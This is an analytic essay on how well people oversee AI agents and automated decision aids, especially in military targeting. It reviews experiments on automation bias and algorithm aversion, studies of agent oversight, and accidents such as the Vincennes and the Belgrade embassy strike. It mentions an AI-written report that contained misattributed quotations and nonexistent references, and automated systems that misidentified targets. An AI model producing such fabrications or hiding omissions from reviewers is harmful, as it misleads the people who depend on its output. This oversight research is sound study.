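An agent's work is harder to check than a short reply, because an error may be in any of dozens of steps. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies with twelve people each. The studies used a web-browsing agent that records its steps in text descriptions and screenshots.

In the first study, employees of a large technology company gave the agent three tasks at once. They could edit its plan, take over the browser and read its log, but person and agent together still got the wrong result in 1 of 9 attempts at ordering a pizza, 5 of 10 attempts at collecting tuna recipes and 10 of 12 attempts at working out the savings from aquarium passes. Newer agents would probably make fewer of these mistakes, but the way people missed them is still instructive. One participant read in the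 log that the agent had added three items to the order and believed it, although the browser showed only two. In the recipe task, the agent had usually not scrolled down to a section whose heading was visible on the page. The finished list contained nothing false, so a person could notice the omission only by looking at the page itself.

The second study was closest to reviewing a package, because the agent had already finished and participants only had to judge whether its answer was correct. Participants used three kinds of summary: a flowchart of the process, an answer with citations, and a specification of the task. They caught the largest share of errors with the specification and the smallest with the flowchart. Those who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent had followed a reasonable process. A reviewer who sees a tidy log of the databases the agent searched could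 likewise trust the package, even if the agent had misread one of the records.

For the last study, the researchers built a new display that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster with it, by 0.65 standard deviations, but their accuracy rose by only 0.18. The researchers did not consider that rise meaningful, although twelve people are too few to rule out a useful gain. When participants missed an error, they were more confident with the new display that the agent was right, by 0.85 standard deviations. A targeting cell that measured only speed and reviewers' confidence would have judged the display a success.

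Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues also noted how hard it is to show people what an agent looked for and didn't find, or which sources it never opened. The same problem arises with the empty search for recent reports on the repair shop. The studies compared only displays and had no group that did the tasks without the agent, so they can't show whether people would have got more tasks right by hand.

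Interviews with software developers suggest how review goes wrong over weeks of ordinary work. Dhanorkar and colleagues (2026), as reported by Mitchell and colleagues, found that experienced developers took shortcuts when overseeing coding agents. They treated the agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed automated tests. They also became distant from the code they were reviewing, and then had trouble finding and fixing even simple problems. One developer with long experience relied too much on the agent when working in an unfamiliar programming language.

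Interviews don't measure error rates, and developers with complaints about agents may be more willing to take part. Developers can also run the code to see whether it works, and according to Gan and Gan, those interviewed helped plan and monitor the agent's work. A targeting analyst who sees only the finished package can do neither, so is likely to know even less about how the agent reached its result.

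### Learning from a summary instead of a search

Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun, marketing researchers, came closest to isolating the effect of not gathering evidence. Their seven experiments, published in 2025, had more than 10,000 participants in total. Participants learned about a practical topic, such as planting a vegetable garden, from either a language model's summary or ordinary web links, and then wrote advice for someone else. In some comparisons, the core facts were the same in both conditions.

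People who had read the summary felt they had learned less deeply. They put less effort into their advice, which was shorter and less original, and readers were less willing to follow it. Adding web links to the summary did not remove the difference in how deeply people felt they had learned.

This fits Bainbridge's suspicion that people learn little from a display that requires no thought, and it supports the first prediction in one respect. Even a summary that omits no important fact may give its reader a shallower understanding than a search would. In the warehouse case, a reviewer with a complete and accurate package might still have less to say when a lawyer asks about the vans.

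However, writing original gardening advice is a different task from finding an error. Someone who has read five websites may give richer advice but be just as likely to miss that one of them is out of date. The participants were also beginners with no professional duty to check anything. An analyst who already knows how repair sites work may need less from the search and read a summary more critically.

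More evidence doesn't always help either. *Generative AI for Analysts* (2025) found that financial analysts' forecasts became less accurate after they gained access to an AI platform from the data company FactSet, which gave them additional information. A statistical model that made its own forecasts from essentially the same information showed no significant decline, and the signals in the analysts' reports were as informative as before. The study attributes the decline to limits on attention and rejects the possibility that analysts were rushing out AI-written reports without reading them properly. The platform wasn't assigned at random, so something else about the analysts who used it could have contributed. If the attention explanation is correct, an agent that attached every source to the warehouse package could overwhelm the reviewer, who would then have the informant's report but not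 take it in.

### When the machine's plan made people better

Layton's second case balances the third. Pilots could pass a storm to the north with a tailwind or to the south against a headwind. All ten pilots with the automatic suggestion went north. Four of the ten who only sketched went south, which used about 3 percent more fuel and took eight minutes longer. Three of the sketching pilots never opened the wind map, so doing the work themselves did not ensure that they looked at the evidence that mattered. In the third case, one sketching pilot flew all the way around the storms and used 24 percent more fuel than necessary.

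Combining the two cases gives a rough idea of when the automatic suggestion is worth having. Suppose that every flight resembles either the second case or the third, and that pilots choose badly as often as they did in the experiment. Let *r* be the share of flights on which the computer's suggestion is poor. Then:

- pilots who only sketch choose badly on 0.4(1 − *r*) + 0.1*r* of flights
- pilots with an automatic suggestion choose badly on 0.4*r* of flights

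If all bad choices are equally harmful, automatic suggestions do more good than harm unless more than 57 percent of them are poor. But flying between two thunderstorms is much worse than wasting some fuel. If it is a hundred times worse, the suggestions do more harm than good once about 1.3 percent of them are poor. These figures only illustrate the reasoning, because they rest on ten pilots per group and two cases that the researchers picked. An agent that catches duplicate records every day could similarly do more harm than good if it occasionally leads a reviewer to approve a strike on a bakery.

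Other evidence also favours assistance. In *Effects of Imperfect Automation Support on Air Traffic Controller (ATCO) Performance* (Rovira and Parasuraman, 2007), controllers detected conflicts between aircraft better and sooner with reliable automation than by hand, but their performance fell significantly when the automation was imperfect. In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 106 experiments on people working with AI. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. They fell short of the better performer mainly in tasks that involved making a decision, as a reviewer's does.

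Airline dispatchers now use a tool much like the one in Layton's experiment. Alaska Airlines tried software called Flyways for six months from mid-2020, and its dispatchers accepted 32 percent of the suggestions, according to Aerospace America. *Alaska Airlines is using artificial intelligence to craft flight plans*, in Popular Science, reports the airline's figure that the AI routes were about 5.3 minutes faster on average than routes people designed. The acceptance rate doesn't show whether the dispatchers rejected the right suggestions. They knew their network well and already had a workable plan when a suggestion arrived, whereas a package reviewer has no plan of their own to compare with the agent's.

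In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) had West Point cadets identify a target for themselves before they received any advice. Because the cadets did not see an answer first, good results from such a test may not carry over to someone who opens a finished package.

### Intelligence analysts

There is very little direct evidence on intelligence analysts. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), a literature review, found no paper that measured whether AI assistance made decisions faster, more accurate or better calibrated. It also found no paper in which a language model fully met the review's standard for verified intelligence. Under that standard, a reader can trace every claim to a source, the product shows where sources disagree, and an analyst checks it for errors. In one study that followed analysts' workflow,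 models produced usable drafts in the early stages, but none wrote an acceptable report on who was behind a complex cyberattack.

AI systems wrote most of the prose in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a research report. According to the report, its human reviewers repeatedly found wrong publication years, misattributed quotations and references to papers that did not exist. A reviewer can catch such errors by looking up the reference, but the report gives no count of the errors its reviewers missed.

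An experiment on targeting analysts would not be technically difficult. Researchers could plant an outdated listing or a discarded report in some packages, randomly assign analysts to the four groups in the table above, and count missed flaws and needless objections. The main obstacle is finding enough analysts. With one flawed package per person, if reviewers of finished packages caught 50 percent of the flaws and builders caught 70 percent, researchers would need about 93 people in each of those two groups to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Giving each analyst several flawed packages would reduce that number, but analysts who kept finding planted errors would soon start looking for them.

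## Experiments with soldiers and cadets on AI target recommendations

Most experiments with military participants have tested whether people accept a recommendation more or less readily when it comes from a machine. They are therefore much better evidence about reviewers who have the facts and the skill but defer to the system than about reviewers who don't know the relevant facts or can no longer interpret an unclear image.

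Reviewers can trust a machine too much or too little. Automation bias means following a machine's wrong advice, or missing a problem because the machine did not flag it. Algorithm aversion means rejecting a machine's correct advice in favour of one's own or another person's judgment. The same reviewer could do both, for example by approving routine packages unread and refusing a sound one because the target seems sensitive.

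### Cadets who classified aircraft

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues had 236 West Point cadets decide from the wing taper, wing tips and tail whether aircraft belonged to their own side or an enemy. After five practice rounds with feedback, the cadets classified ten partly obscured aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds an AI system or a human analyst then gave an opinion, and the cadets could change their answer. The researchers made the advice right or wrong at random. They compared the cadets with 702 civilians from nine countries, all aged 25 or under with some university education, who had done the same task in 2022.

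The main analysis covers the five easier rounds, in which people could check the advice against the picture. Cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 percent of trials and civilians in 9.0 percent. By the researchers' count, both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of trials. A regression that adjusted for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI gave higher rates of following wrong advice, at 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for civilians.

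The rates differ mainly because they are shares of different totals. The lower two appear to be the errors divided by all trials with AI advice, including those where the advice was right and this error was impossible. The regression uses only trials with wrong advice. The table assumes that exactly half of the advice was wrong.

| | Cadets | Civilians |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Easier trials with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
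| Followed wrong advice | 20 | 143 |
| As a share of all these trials | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| As a share of trials with wrong advice | 7.8% | 18.0% |
| Did not switch after correct advice | 229 | 718 |
| As a share of all these trials | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| As a share of trials with correct advice | 89% | 90% |

The higher rates are more useful for targeting, because they show how often people gave way when the machine was wrong.

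The 45 percent figure for algorithm aversion is doubtful. Cadets kept their first answer in about 89 percent of the trials with correct advice (229 cases), but a cadet who is already right has no reason to switch when the system agrees. Cadets classified 77 percent of the practice aircraft correctly, so in many of those cases the system probably just agreed with them. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that people may keep an answer because they are confident in it, not because they distrust the algorithm. Their finding that aversion was far more common than automation bias is therefore unreliable.

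The cadets' advantage over civilians is also hard to interpret. The civilians identified only 52 percent of the practice aircraft correctly, barely better than guessing, so they had good reason to take advice. The gap remained after the regression adjusted for this, but five practice rounds measure skill only roughly. The groups also differed in nationality, and they were surveyed three years apart, a period in which language models came into common use. The researchers argue that identifying aircraft doesn't depend on knowing about technology, and suggest that the cadets' training and exposure to AI helped them. However, their index of AI knowledge and experience did not predict who followed wrong advice.

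Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when told that the adviser had been extensively tested as when told that it was still in testing. Whether the adviser was a person or an algorithm made no significant difference. Kahn and colleagues see the cadets' response to the testing information as well-calibrated trust, and it was reasonable given what the cadets knew. But the adviser described as extensively tested was no more accurate than the other, so the description alone changed their answers. A contractor's claims about an agent's test results could influence reviewers in the same way.

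Three features of the design limit what it can show about target packages:

- Cadets formed their own view before any advice arrived, while a package reviewer reads "launcher repair" first.
- The experiment could not detect errors of omission, such as failing to ask about a bakery that the system never mentioned.
- The main analysis leaves out the harder rounds, where a hidden feature made the advice impossible to check. A reviewer reading a claim about what happens inside a building is often in that position.

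People who make a judgment before seeing an AI's advice can still be swayed by it. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* reports two experiments in which participants identified enemies and civilian allies, then received random feedback from a robot. Their accuracy fell by about 20 percent. They were less willing to reverse an identification of a civilian than of an enemy, which suggests that bad advice to attack may persuade people less than bad advice to hold fire.

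### Strike proposals from officers and from a system

A larger study came closer to a real targeting cell. For *Black Box Warfare*, published in the Journal of Conflict Resolution in July 2026, Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a replica of an AI decision-support system for military targeting and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel.

Shereshevsky (2026) reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that participants approved strikes more readily on intelligence from human officers than on intelligence from the system. The difference was clearest when a strike would cause heavy collateral damage. More detailed information eliminated the gap, and the researchers found no evidence of automation bias.

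Male participants, political conservatives and people who felt vengeful towards the adversary approved more strikes, according to a reader's summary of the paper in the comments on Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026).

*The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, a University of Haifa project description, outlines an experiment in which participants assess target intelligence produced by either AI or human analysts. Both groups receive a finished product, so no participant searches databases or weighs an informant's report against an intercepted message. The experiment therefore tests trust in the source of a package and cannot show what people lose by not building it.

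It also compares deference to a machine with deference to people. If participants trusted both too much but approved slightly fewer of the system's proposals than of the officers', the comparison would still show algorithm aversion. Approval rates alone also don't show which group judged better, because that depends on whether the strikes each group refused were flawed or sound.

Under signal detection theory, general suspicion does little to help a reviewer who lacks information. The competent reviewer in the earlier example, with a sensitivity of 2, objected to 84 of 100 flawed packages and 16 of 100 sound ones. Suppose distrust of the machine lowers the threshold for objecting by half a standard deviation. The reviewer would then object to 93 flawed packages and 31 sound ones. If half of the flawed packages contained no trace of their flaws, the more suspicious reviewer would catch only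 62 of the 100, because packages with hidden flaws would still draw objections no more often than sound ones.

The extra information in the second experiment included three pieces of source data for each strike, according to the same reader. Another commenter, who described past work with intelligence analysts, asked how anyone shown some of the inputs could tell whether the system was leaving out others. The warehouse package also cites three sources, all pointing to launcher repair because the agent dropped the informant's report. Extra detail that doesn't show what is missing could still make a reviewer more willing to approve such a package.

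### Gunners who could see the target

People may give a machine's advice little weight when they can see the evidence themselves. *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, 2024) tested 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy. Each trainee played a gunner protecting a reconnaissance team from 500 metres away. They watched twelve video clips and could fire only after positively identifying hostile intent. The person on screen held a rifle or a camera in some clips, and a gun or a phone in others. Labels imitating those of object-recognition software were correct, wrong or absent.

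The first 54 trainees watched clear footage, and the labels had no significant effect on whether they decided correctly. The researchers suspected the task was too easy, so they darkened and blurred the clips for another 27 trainees. Correct decisions fell from 77.6 to 69.4 percent, but the labels still had no significant effect.

The ease of the task does not fully explain this. The camera had an unusual shape, and trainees often mistook it for a weapon. By the researchers' model, trainees who saw a wrong label in the clear clips had a 94 percent chance of deciding correctly about a uniformed person with a rifle, but only a 32 percent chance if the person had the camera. A correct label would have raised the camera figure only to about 35 percent. The trainees seem to have ignored the software where it could have helped them most.

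In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues suggested that their briefing may have contributed, because it warned trainees that labels could be wrong. They also suggested that people prefer what they see themselves to second-hand information. Trainees were mostly confident in their decisions even when they were wrong, and were more confident with blurred footage than with clear footage.

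The experiment was too small to rule out a useful or harmful effect. In the blurred footage, the model's estimated accuracy for a uniformed person with a rifle was 87 percent with a wrong label and 70 percent with no label, and even that difference was not statistically significant. Trainees also reported more influence from the labels than their decisions showed. With blurred footage, 45 percent of their answers about wrong labels described a negative effect on their decision-making.

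An analyst who opens the warehouse picture and examines the vans is in a similar position to these trainees, whereas a reviewer who reads only the agent's description has no observations of their own to compare it with.

### What officers say they would trust

In October 2023, Paul Lushenko of the US Army War College asked nearly a hundred senior officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges what would make them trust military AI. Each officer rated nine hypothetical AI-enabled technologies for use in a large war. The descriptions randomly varied features such as accuracy, human control and expected casualties, so the analysis could separate their effects.

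Lushenko (2026) reported in *AI, trust, and the war room* that average trust, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.70 for the most precise technologies and 0.59 for the least precise. It was 0.68 when people and machines shared control and 0.59 when the machine was fully autonomous. Trust fell to 0.47 for technologies that would put the most civilians at risk. International regulation raised trust, but whether China or Russia had the same technology made no clear difference. Lushenko concluded that officers do not simply defer to machines, contrary to what some scholars had claimed.

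The survey supports that conclusion for officers' opinions, but it did not test whether an officer who distrusts inaccurate machines can recognise an inaccurate package. One officer wanted accuracy above 95 percent for strike systems with no human to hold accountable. At 95 percent, a reviewer would see on average 19 correct packages for every wrong one. Meeting the officer's condition for trust could therefore create the long run of good results in which people stop checking.

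Lushenko later gave the survey to nearly 500 cadets in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which trains future officers at civilian universities. Writing for the Modern War Institute, he reported that the cadets trusted AI more than the senior officers did and were more willing to work with AI that misidentified targets, particularly when it contributed most to the mission. If that attitude lasts, the people most likely to start their careers as reviewers may also be the most tolerant of an agent's mistakes.

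### The dispute over automation bias in targeting

Shereshevsky argues that the belief in automation bias in targeting has become close to conventional wisdom without evidence. Legal and ethical scholars often assume that commanders will defer to AI so much that human judgment becomes little more than a formality. In Shereshevsky's view, they overlook research on algorithm aversion, which suggests that people are reluctant to rely on machines when the stakes are high, as they are in targeting. Shereshevsky does not claim that *Black Box Warfare* settles the question, and describes it as a single study with clear limitations.

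The results from West Point and Australia support this criticism, since neither group followed machines blindly. But Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, ranked automation bias as the chief danger when people and machines work together. Kahn did not think placing a person in front of a machine was enough to prevent it. Both can be true if military training makes people resistant to automation bias at first and the danger comes from how they use a system over time.

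The main reply to Shereshevsky is that one-off scenarios cannot show the effects of long, reliable use. The volunteers who monitored a steady engine system began to miss its failures after about 20 minutes. Kahn and colleagues themselves cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which concluded that people make more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varies. The West Point cadets saw only ten aircraft and received wrong advice half the time, so they could not build trust through experience.

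One military study, *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), randomly assigned 62 US cadets to work with either a robot or a human assistant for three months. The assistants helped with simulated command tasks that included validating targets. Afterwards the cadets chose how to divide deaths between soldiers and civilians. Their assistants then advised them to minimise total deaths, which in this scenario meant sacrificing civilians. Twenty of the 41 cadets with a robot and ten of the 21 with a human changed their answer. When the assistants then gave the opposite advice, 28 of those 30 changed again.

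After three months, the cadets treated the machine's advice much like a person's, with no sign of the aversion reported in *Black Box Warfare*. However, moral choices have no correct answer, so the experiment could not measure errors. The researchers did not give the same test at the start, so they can't show that working together increased the robot's influence. They also had no group that answered repeatedly without advice, so they can't rule out that some cadets changed their minds simply because someone asked again.

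Long use could also reduce trust. Lushenko cites research in which people start with high trust in AI and lose it as they see mistakes. But targeting reviewers may never learn about the AI's mistakes, so their trust seems more likely to grow than to fall. No experiment has tested this with military staff.

Volume may also matter. Shereshevsky argues that AI could greatly expand lawful destruction, and illustrates this by contrasting a human-led process that finds a hundred targets a year with an AI system that finds fifty a day. At fifty a day, a single reviewer working eight hours would have less than ten minutes for each package. No participant in these experiments worked under that load for weeks.

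Press reports have described Israeli operators approving targets from an AI system called Lavender in as little as 20 seconds. A reader of Schneier on Security contrasted those reports with the aversion reported in *Black Box Warfare* and wondered whether personnel behave differently when researchers are watching. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports of decisions made within seconds were probably wrong.

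Shereshevsky is right that researchers have not demonstrated automation bias among working targeting staff. The experiments so far don't rule it out either, because they leave out the long runs of correct advice most likely to produce it. Even a reviewer with a strong aversion to algorithms would be unaware of the bakery when reviewing the warehouse package.

### Building a package compared with receiving one

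No study has compared situation awareness or error detection in analysts who built a target package with those in analysts who received one. The West Point cadets did part of the work themselves, but they classified a picture that someone else had supplied. The Israeli participants judged proposals, and the Australian trainees judged a scene in front of them. Two predictions therefore remain untested on military targeting staff: that reviewers know less than builders about what was left out, and that they miss more errors.

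Recruiting enough participants may be easier than the work on intelligence analysts suggested. The two-group comparison outlined for analysts needed about 186 people, and *Black Box Warfare* recruited more than ten times as many military personnel, though they were not necessarily targeting specialists. Time is probably a bigger problem, since the West Point survey took a median of 12 minutes, while building even a simplified package could take hours.

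A course like the one Tossell and colleagues used would provide that time. Instructors could randomly assign some trainees to build packages for three months and others to review an agent's packages. Researchers could measure both groups' situation awareness and error detection, then have everyone build a package without the agent. Also testing both groups at the start would show whether the reviewers had lost skill or never gained it.

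## Investigations of accidents and mistaken strikes before AI agents

None of the experiments on military staff lasted longer than three months, and the participants knew that no lives depended on their answers. Accident investigators study professionals at work, some of whom had used the same equipment for years. The investigators can often recover what a machine displayed and ask survivors what they believed at the time. But they rarely study the days when nothing went wrong, so their reports are more useful for learning how a failure happened than how common such failures are.

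### The cruise ship Royal Majesty

On 9 June 1995 the Royal Majesty left Bermuda for Boston with 1,509 people aboard. The next night it ran aground near Nantucket Island, about 17 nautical miles from where its officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the voyage in *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997).

About 52 minutes after departure, the GPS antenna cable came loose. The GPS receiver switched to dead reckoning, estimating the ship's position from its speed and heading without correcting for wind or current. The receiver, which was in the chart room behind the main console, chirped for one second and showed "SOL" and "DR" in small letters. The autopilot's software did not check for the change and kept steering by the receiver's positions. Wind and sea pushed the ship off course by about half a mile an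 hour, probably too little to look strange in any single hour.

The officers plotted the ship's position on a chart every hour, as the captain required. But they copied the positions from the GPS receiver, so the chart was bound to agree with the electronic map. An alarm for bad position data had the same weakness, because it compared the GPS position with the autopilot's dead reckoning, and once the cable had failed, both calculations used the same speed and heading.

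The ship also carried Loran-C, a separate radio navigation system, which showed the correct position when the ship ran aground. One officer testified that he had compared the two systems twice that afternoon and found them about a mile apart. The NTSB concluded that nobody had been deliberately cross-checking them, because the officers should not have missed such a large discrepancy.

As the ship neared land, the chief officer expected to pass a buoy that marked the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes, and a target appeared on the radar at about the right time and place. He couldn't see it in the glare of the setting sun, but the displays showed the ship on course, so he felt no need to confirm what it was. The target was probably a different buoy, which marked a wreck. He told the captain that they had passed the entrance buoy but did not mention that he had never seen it.

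The second officer took the next watch and did not find the next buoy. He told the captain he had seen it, because he had "checked the GPS and was on track". Lookouts reported red lights, which were on Nantucket, and then blue and white water ahead, but he took no action beyond acknowledging the reports.

The officers who overlooked "DR" didn't know they had lost the satellite signal. The second officer had evidence from the lookouts but trusted the display instead. The captain was in an approver's position. He kept asking about the buoys, but his officers based their answers on the same display he was trying to check.

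The hourly plotting is the closest parallel to package review. If a reviewer checks "launcher repair" against the database the agent copied it from, the two will match whether or not anyone repairs launchers at the site.

The depth alarm, a much simpler safeguard, had also failed because it was still at its harbour setting, which made it useless at sea. At its usual setting, it might have warned the second officer 40 minutes before the grounding.

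### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris fell from 35,000 feet into the Atlantic. The fall took less than four and a half minutes, according to Flight Safety Foundation, and killed all 228 people aboard. France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA, published its conclusions in *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012).

The captain had left two copilots at the controls. Ice crystals then probably blocked the tubes that measure airspeed, and the airspeed readings became inconsistent. The autopilot disconnected, and the flight controls switched to a mode with fewer automatic protections. AIN's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012) quotes the bureau as saying that the pilots made "inappropriate control inputs that destabilized the flight path".

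Within a minute the aircraft was outside the limits of safe flight, and the captain had not yet returned, according to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*. Neither copilot called for the unreliable-airspeed procedure. BEA dated the last phase of the flight from the moment a stall warning sounded. Flying magazine quoted the bureau's finding that the pilots were "completely surprised" and ended in a "total loss of cognitive control of the situation".

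AVweb reports that neither copilot had ever trained to fly the aircraft by hand at high altitude, so they had no such skill to lose, even though this looks like a case of skill decay. Recruits who only ever review packages would be in a similar position if they had to build one. Surprise may also have kept the copilots from using skills they did have, and investigators can't separate the two explanations from one flight alone.

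Air France 447 is a less useful guide to package review than the Royal Majesty. Its autopilot handed control back to the pilots, which made the failure obvious. That is more like an agent going offline than a plausible package with a mistake in it.

### Patriot batteries in Iraq

*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that US crews of the Patriot air and missile defence system engaged nine ballistic missiles and two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The aircraft were a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, and three airmen died. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, studied the shootdowns at the request of the general commanding the Army's air defence centre.

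Patriot's software classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. The crew fired in self-defence, as the rules allowed against such missiles.

Commanders then left the system in automatic mode but kept the launchers on standby, so that somebody could take a second look before anything fired. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes this safeguard and how it failed. Radar interference later created a false track that the system reported as a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare the launchers, but in automatic mode a ready launcher fires by itself, and he either didn't know that the batteries were in that mode or forgot. The interceptor searched for the nonexistent missile and hit the F/A-18 instead.

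A person had to act before Patriot could fire, so the battalion could have said that a human controlled the engagement, but that person misunderstood what the action would do. An approver could make the same mistake by thinking that a package is going forward for further checks when it is going to the planners.

Hawley traced the problem to well before the war. Operational tests had shown that the software sometimes misclassified aircraft, but the crews' training didn't cover this. After the 1991 Gulf War, Patriot units had learned to react quickly and to trust the system "without question". Army investigators criticised the training as "rote drills". According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills needed for situational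 awareness "have atrophied". If so, the change of mission may have caused as much of the loss of situation awareness as the automation did.

The crews also had little information to check the software against. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that the electronic system for identifying friendly aircraft had performed very poorly. Data links between air defence systems were so weak that a battery could be "very much alone". Even a more sceptical crew in that position would have lacked the information to identify what was in the sky.

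The error rate depends on what one counts. Two of Patriot's 11 engagements, or 18 percent, hit friendly aircraft. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so Patriot shot down roughly one friendly aircraft for every 20,000 flights. The Defense Science Board used an even larger count, estimating that the 60 batteries had millions of chances to mistake a friendly aircraft for a threat. None of these figures includes the times when a crew correctly overruled the software, which are needed to judge the crews as reviewers.

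### The USS Vincennes

In an earlier case, a warship's crew misread correct data from its combat system. On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard, according to Time's *Blaming Men, Not Machines*. In the Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), Navy investigators compared the crew's testimony with recordings from the ship's Aegis combat system.

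The Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from an airfield that military aircraft also used. An operator picked up an identification code that the Navy associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. The code may have come from a military aircraft on the ground, because the operator's equipment kept receiving signals from the airfield unless someone adjusted it by hand. The operator announced an F-14, and the crew continued to identify the airliner as one.

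A sailor looked for the flight in the airline schedule and missed it. Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* attributes this partly to the dark control room, time zone differences and the flight's late departure. One officer called out that it might be a commercial aircraft, and the captain raised a hand to show he had heard.

In the last minute or so, crew members reported that the aircraft was diving towards the ship. The recordings contradict them.

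| | Aegis recordings | What crew members reported or recalled |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Altitude around the time of firing | Nearly 13,000 feet and climbing | About 7,800 feet and descending |
| Speed | About 385 knots | About 445 knots |
| Identification code | One that civilian aircraft use | One that Iranian F-14s used |

The captain's adviser on air threats passed on the reports that the aircraft was diving without looking at the screen in front of him, which showed it climbing. He said afterwards that he had "no reason to doubt them". Medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfillment" as an explanation, in which people who are sure of what is happening reject data that doesn't fit. The investigating admiral thought the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on the system's data.

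A nearby frigate, the USS Sides, tracked the same aircraft. Its captain saw it at 11,000 feet and judged it no threat, and some of his crew identified it as a civilian flight. This is the closest any of these cases comes to having a control group, but the comparison is weak because the Sides was not in the gunfight and its captain based his judgment partly on how far from his own ship the aircraft would pass.

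Senior officers who read the same evidence disagreed about how much the false reports had affected the captain's decision. The general in charge of US Central Command wrote that the last report of a dive "may have been pivotal". The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff thought it was unlikely to have been decisive, because the captain had less than five minutes and could not rule out an attack.

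The adviser mistakenly deferred to colleagues when he could have checked the source himself. Telling people to trust their own judgment over the machine's would not have helped on the Vincennes, and it would be equally poor advice for a reviewer whose agent has correctly flagged two conflicting records.

### The Chinese embassy in Belgrade

On 7 May 1999, during NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia, five US guided bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists, according to Intel Today's *On This Day — USAF Bombs Chinese Embassy in Belgrade (May 7 1999)* (2022). People had built the target package and other people had reviewed it. *DCI Statement on the Belgrade Chinese Embassy Bombing* (Tenet, 1999), CIA director George Tenet's explanation of the mistake to Congress that July, is the source for the sequence below.

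The CIA wanted to nominate the headquarters of a Yugoslav military procurement agency as a target. It had the street address but needed coordinates, and none of the three maps it used showed the building. An intelligence officer estimated the position with a technique that soldiers use to locate distant objects on land. The technique gives only an approximate location and is unsuitable for aiming bombs. The officer mistakenly picked the Chinese embassy, which was about 300 metres from the headquarters.

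The CIA reviewed the nomination at three meetings, but nobody asked how the officer had found the building. The package contained no warning about the location, so reviewers at US European Command and on the Joint Staff assumed it was accurate. They compared the coordinates with a database into which an analyst had entered the same coordinates. Tenet called this check "circular", and the hourly plotting on the Royal Majesty had the same flaw.

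A search for embassies and other protected sites nearby also found nothing, because every database that listed the embassy gave the address it had left in 1996, four miles away. Satellite pictures showed no flags or seals. Planners did notice a sports facility near the target and chose to strike at midnight, when it would be empty. Three in the morning seemed the safest time to hit the warehouse for much the same reason.

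Some CIA employees knew where the embassy was, and a 1997 report gave its correct address, but nobody consulted those employees or entered the address in the database. One intelligence officer who had no part in the targeting almost stopped the strike. He heard of the nomination by chance and remembered reading that the headquarters stood a block away, though he never suspected that the targeted building was an embassy. Three days before the bombing, he telephoned the officer in Naples who was responsible for the target. That evening he found information that supported his doubts, but he left for training without passing it on. When he called again on 7 May, the aircraft was already on its way. The people in Naples said they understood him to mean that the building was still a legitimate target.

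This account comes from the agency that made the mistake, and Time's *How Spooks Botched Belgrade Bombing* reported that the Chinese government did not accept the US explanation. But House intelligence committee staff had conducted their own interviews and read the original documents, and the committee's chairman and senior Democrat described much the same failures at the hearing.

The Belgrade case weakens one argument for keeping human builders. The officer who built the package could have told any reviewer how he had found the building, but nobody asked. Building the package didn't expose the error to him either, because his method caused it. An agent that searched more widely might have found the 1997 report, but one limited to the targeting databases would have repeated the mistake and perhaps presented the coordinates with more confidence.

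The case does support the idea that people remember things that no database contains. The officer who raised the alarm relied on something he had read years earlier. If analysts stop reading such material because agents read it for them, fewer people will remember it.

John Hamre, the deputy defense secretary, testified alongside Tenet that the approval process normally covered whether a target was legitimate and how to limit the damage, but not whether the coordinates were right. He wanted folders to include how the analyst had located a target and how confident the analyst was. An agent could easily supply both, but its stated confidence would be useful only if someone had tested it against real results.

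### How much an accident can prove

One well-documented accident is enough to refute a claim that something cannot happen. The 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade showed that several layers of human review can fail to catch a wrong location. But accident investigations can't show how often reviewers miss such errors, because investigators choose cases in which something went wrong.

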